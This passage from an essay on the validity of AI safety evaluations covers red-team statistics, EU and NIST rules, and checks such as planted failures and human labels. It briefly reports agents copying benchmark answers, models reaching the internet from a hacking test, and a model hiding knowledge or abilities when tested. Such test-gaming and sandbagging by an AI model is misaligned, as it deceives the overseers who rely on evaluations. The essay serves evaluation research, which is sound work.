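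The ladder can also favour a few skilled attacks over a long list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish these two cases. Kaur also warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial, because the attacker bases each one on the last.

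These calculations would not have caught most of the eight mismatches, because they assume that the test prompts represent the prompts the model will receive in use. Kaur acknowledges that if they do not, a clean test sets no limit on the harm rate in use. A developer could run 92,097 prompts in English and learn little about how the model behaves in Swahili. In the reporting template, Kaur therefore also asks how far the test prompts differ from real ones and how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

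### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to an official requirement to check whether an evaluation fits its setting. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree that the evaluations in their full risk assessments will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity requires results good enough "to be used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use.

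Several other provisions match problems in the eight cases:

- Testers must at least match the skill of the relevant attackers at getting results from a model, and must match its expected use, including its tools.
- They must test safeguards under attack, for example by jailbreaking the model or training it further.
- Developers must report the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for safety would no longer hold. These are voiding conditions for the whole safety case.
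- They must update the report if such a condition arises, if the model gains tools or its use changes materially, or if new developments undermine the external validity of their tests. If they change a released model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the new version.

Developers also have to give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and regulators can ask for more. Five samples are a weak check on a grader, because an error that affects one output in ten would be missing from all five 59% of the time.

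The code's definition of rigour does not mention construct validity, although the lack of it was the problem when an exam meant to detect knowledge gave low scores to a model that was only hiding it. The chapter's drafters also assumed that it would apply to only five to 15 companies, so it doesn't cover most sellers of synthetic data or designers of image classifiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with another year for models released before August 2025. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will interpret "external validity".

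### Guidance from NIST and an international network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion document, AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmarks. According to a summary by the blog Future Ethics, AI 800-3 warns that testers confuse a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions with its "generalized accuracy", meaning its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. It recommends that testers choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST tried this approach on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. Like the claims ladder,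 the approach can't justify applying a result to a different pool of questions.

NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes that test AI, states that it doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards, automated refusal tests, the special problems of testing agents, or the interpretation of results. Every evaluation should make its limits this clear. But most of the eight cases involve at least one subject the guidance excludes, and in all of them people misinterpreted a result.

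### Five checks before reuse

The tester can set a baseline by trying to get a good score without consulting the model, as Das and colleagues did with WikiMIA. This check works for any test of whether a model reveals something.

A **planted failure** is a problem the tester creates on purpose to see whether the test finds it. Kaur calls for the same thing with a "positive control", a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. For the WMDP exam, a model with ordinary refusal training would have served this purpose, since it still had the knowledge but scored close to guessing.

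Ten planted failures are enough for a rough check, but they have to resemble the real ones. If a test finds all ten, its true detection rate for failures of that kind is probably at least 74%, because a test with a lower rate would find all ten less than 5% of the time. Kaur points out that a model may hide an ability when it detects a test. If the reference model doesn't do this, the check would overstate the test's detection rate.

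One check is to study how the new defence works and adapt the attack to it. This is the hardest check to judge from outside, because a weak attack and a strong defence can produce similar results. Nie and colleagues' adapted test of DiffPure had this problem. It helps to try the attack first on a deliberately weakened version of the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the full defence is little evidence that the defence is strong.

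**Fresh human labels for the judge.** People label a random sample of the new system's answers that the judge has assessed, including answers it called harmless. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts, which might influence them. Checking 200 flagged answers instead of 50 halves the margin of error on the judge's precision, to about seven percentage points if the precision is 60%.

A small trial in the new setting can catch such failures. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking them for advice about health and money, and a judge model rated the safety of their answers from 1 to 7. When the judge knew nothing about the user, it rated the answers about 5, or "safe". When it saw that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of heavy debt, isolation or chronic illness, it rated the same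 answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding some of these details to the users' questions did not fully close the gap.

Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not validate the judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the drop appeared for all three models and both subjects, which is a good reason to run a larger study before relying on ratings made for an average user.

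A small trial is likely to find only frequent failures. If a system fails 10% of the time in the new setting, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance is only 26%.

### Matching the checks to the cases

For each mismatch, the table lists a check that would have exposed it. Most of the costs given are those of the studies that eventually found the problems, so a tester who only wanted a warning might spend less.

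| Reused evaluation | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset-wide privacy scores | Planted unusual records, scored separately | 64 trained models per defence |
| Membership tests on web text | Baseline that ignores the model | A date search or word-count classifier |
| Image attacks on randomised defences | Adapted attack that averages over the noise | About 4,000 cleanings per picture |
| Static attacks on language-model defences | Adapted attack | 160 attempts per case for one method, plus checks by hand |
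| Automatic harm graders | Fresh human labels | 50 to 200 answers per model and attack |
| Chat refusal tests, for agents | Small trial with imitation tools | About $120 for six models |
| English refusal tests, for other languages | Small trial in each language | About two hours on a laptop, plus native speakers' time |
| Exams for removed knowledge | Planted failure: a model that hides what it knows | One extra model with refusal training |
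| Biology exams, for novices in a laboratory | Randomised trial | 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work |
| Question-answering scores, for agents | People reading the logs | A review of every task, with judge models to select logs |

Most of these checks cost little compared with developing a leading model. The exception is the biology case, where so few novices finished the core tasks that a small trial would have been almost useless.

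The agent case also requires reading the logs, which is not one of the five checks, because only the logs showed that some agents had copied their answers. Planted tests can still help. If someone completes a task correctly by hand and the grader rejects the result, the task is flawed. This test would probably have exposed the airline tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the airline's policy. Before a hacking test, someone can also try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. That should have revealed the connection that Anthropic and its partner had left on by mistake, but not the route that OpenAI's models found.

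The matches in the table were made with hindsight. Someone without it might have planted the wrong failure or tried the wrong language, so running several quick checks is safer than choosing the one that seems most relevant.

### Whether people complete and read the records

Developers don't publish most of this information. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Their software searches only selected public sources, so it may have missed some documents, but a later user would have trouble finding those too.

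When a developer and an outsider both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers filled in none. Reuel and colleagues also note that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, which take effort to complete and repeat information from other documents.

Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials. Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an early model, gave a worse answer than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a single answer is harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

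These figures concern what developers publish, and there is much less evidence on whether anyone reads it. In some of the eight cases, people reused a result despite a warning, such as Li and colleagues' warning about open-weight models or the caution about randomised defences in AutoAttack's documentation. These cases don't prove that warnings are useless, because a collection of failures leaves out the times when a warning stopped someone from misusing a test.

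A completed form can also give false assurance. Yu and colleagues worry that companies could use their proposals for "compliance theater". Outside review reduces this risk, as does a rule limiting what a developer may claim when an entry is missing. For example, if nobody has validated the judge on a new model's answers, the developer could report how many answers the judge flagged but not how many were harmful.

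### Objections about speed and comparison

The EU code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is a long time for a developer that releases a new model every few weeks. But the code allows lighter tests during development and doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Writing the record should take little time if testers do it during the evaluation. Kaur notes that most entries in the reporting template are facts the laboratory already has.

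Cost is a more serious objection for small research groups. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough evaluation could widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. When a full study is too expensive, they recommend a rough calculation that links the test result to the decision.

One example estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. It multiplies a 0.6% jailbreak success rate by the share of real queries that are jailbreaks (about 1%), the share of violations that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year. The lawsuit figure is especially doubtful, because it comes from comparing US copyright cases with requests to remove material from websites. But a reader can see that assumption and replace it, which isn't possible when a report gives only a success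 rate.

Some people argue that everyone should use the same tests so that results are comparable. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST's new voluntary programme will offer common data, metrics and scoring, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme keeps its test data separate from training data, which removes one common source of misleading scores.

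Comparisons on common tests are often less reliable without good records, because two scores with the same label may come from different settings. When more than one organisation had reported results on the same metric, Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups.

Comparing models also takes more data than many common tests contain. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has a 19% chance. A test of that size can detect large differences between models, but often not the smaller ones that decide a ranking.

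### Assumptions nobody thought to list

Documentation can't include assumptions that an evaluation's designers never noticed. Barnett and Thiergart say their own list of assumptions is incomplete. They think assumptions about AI systems that act on their own are especially hard to justify, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no person has considered. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks test only for known risks and that just two look for entirely unforeseen ones. They recommend more open-ended testing and adding a safety margin when developers use a test result to estimate real risk.

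This is a good argument against treating a completed record as proof that a test fits. It is a weaker argument against records in general, because the assumptions that failed in most of these cases were easy to state: the attacker can't change the model, the model has no tools, the requests are in English.

Evaluators have reason to run the checks as well as write the record, because some checks can expose an assumption that nobody has identified. For example, the blind test on the Project Gutenberg books detected formatting changes that the dataset's designers had missed.
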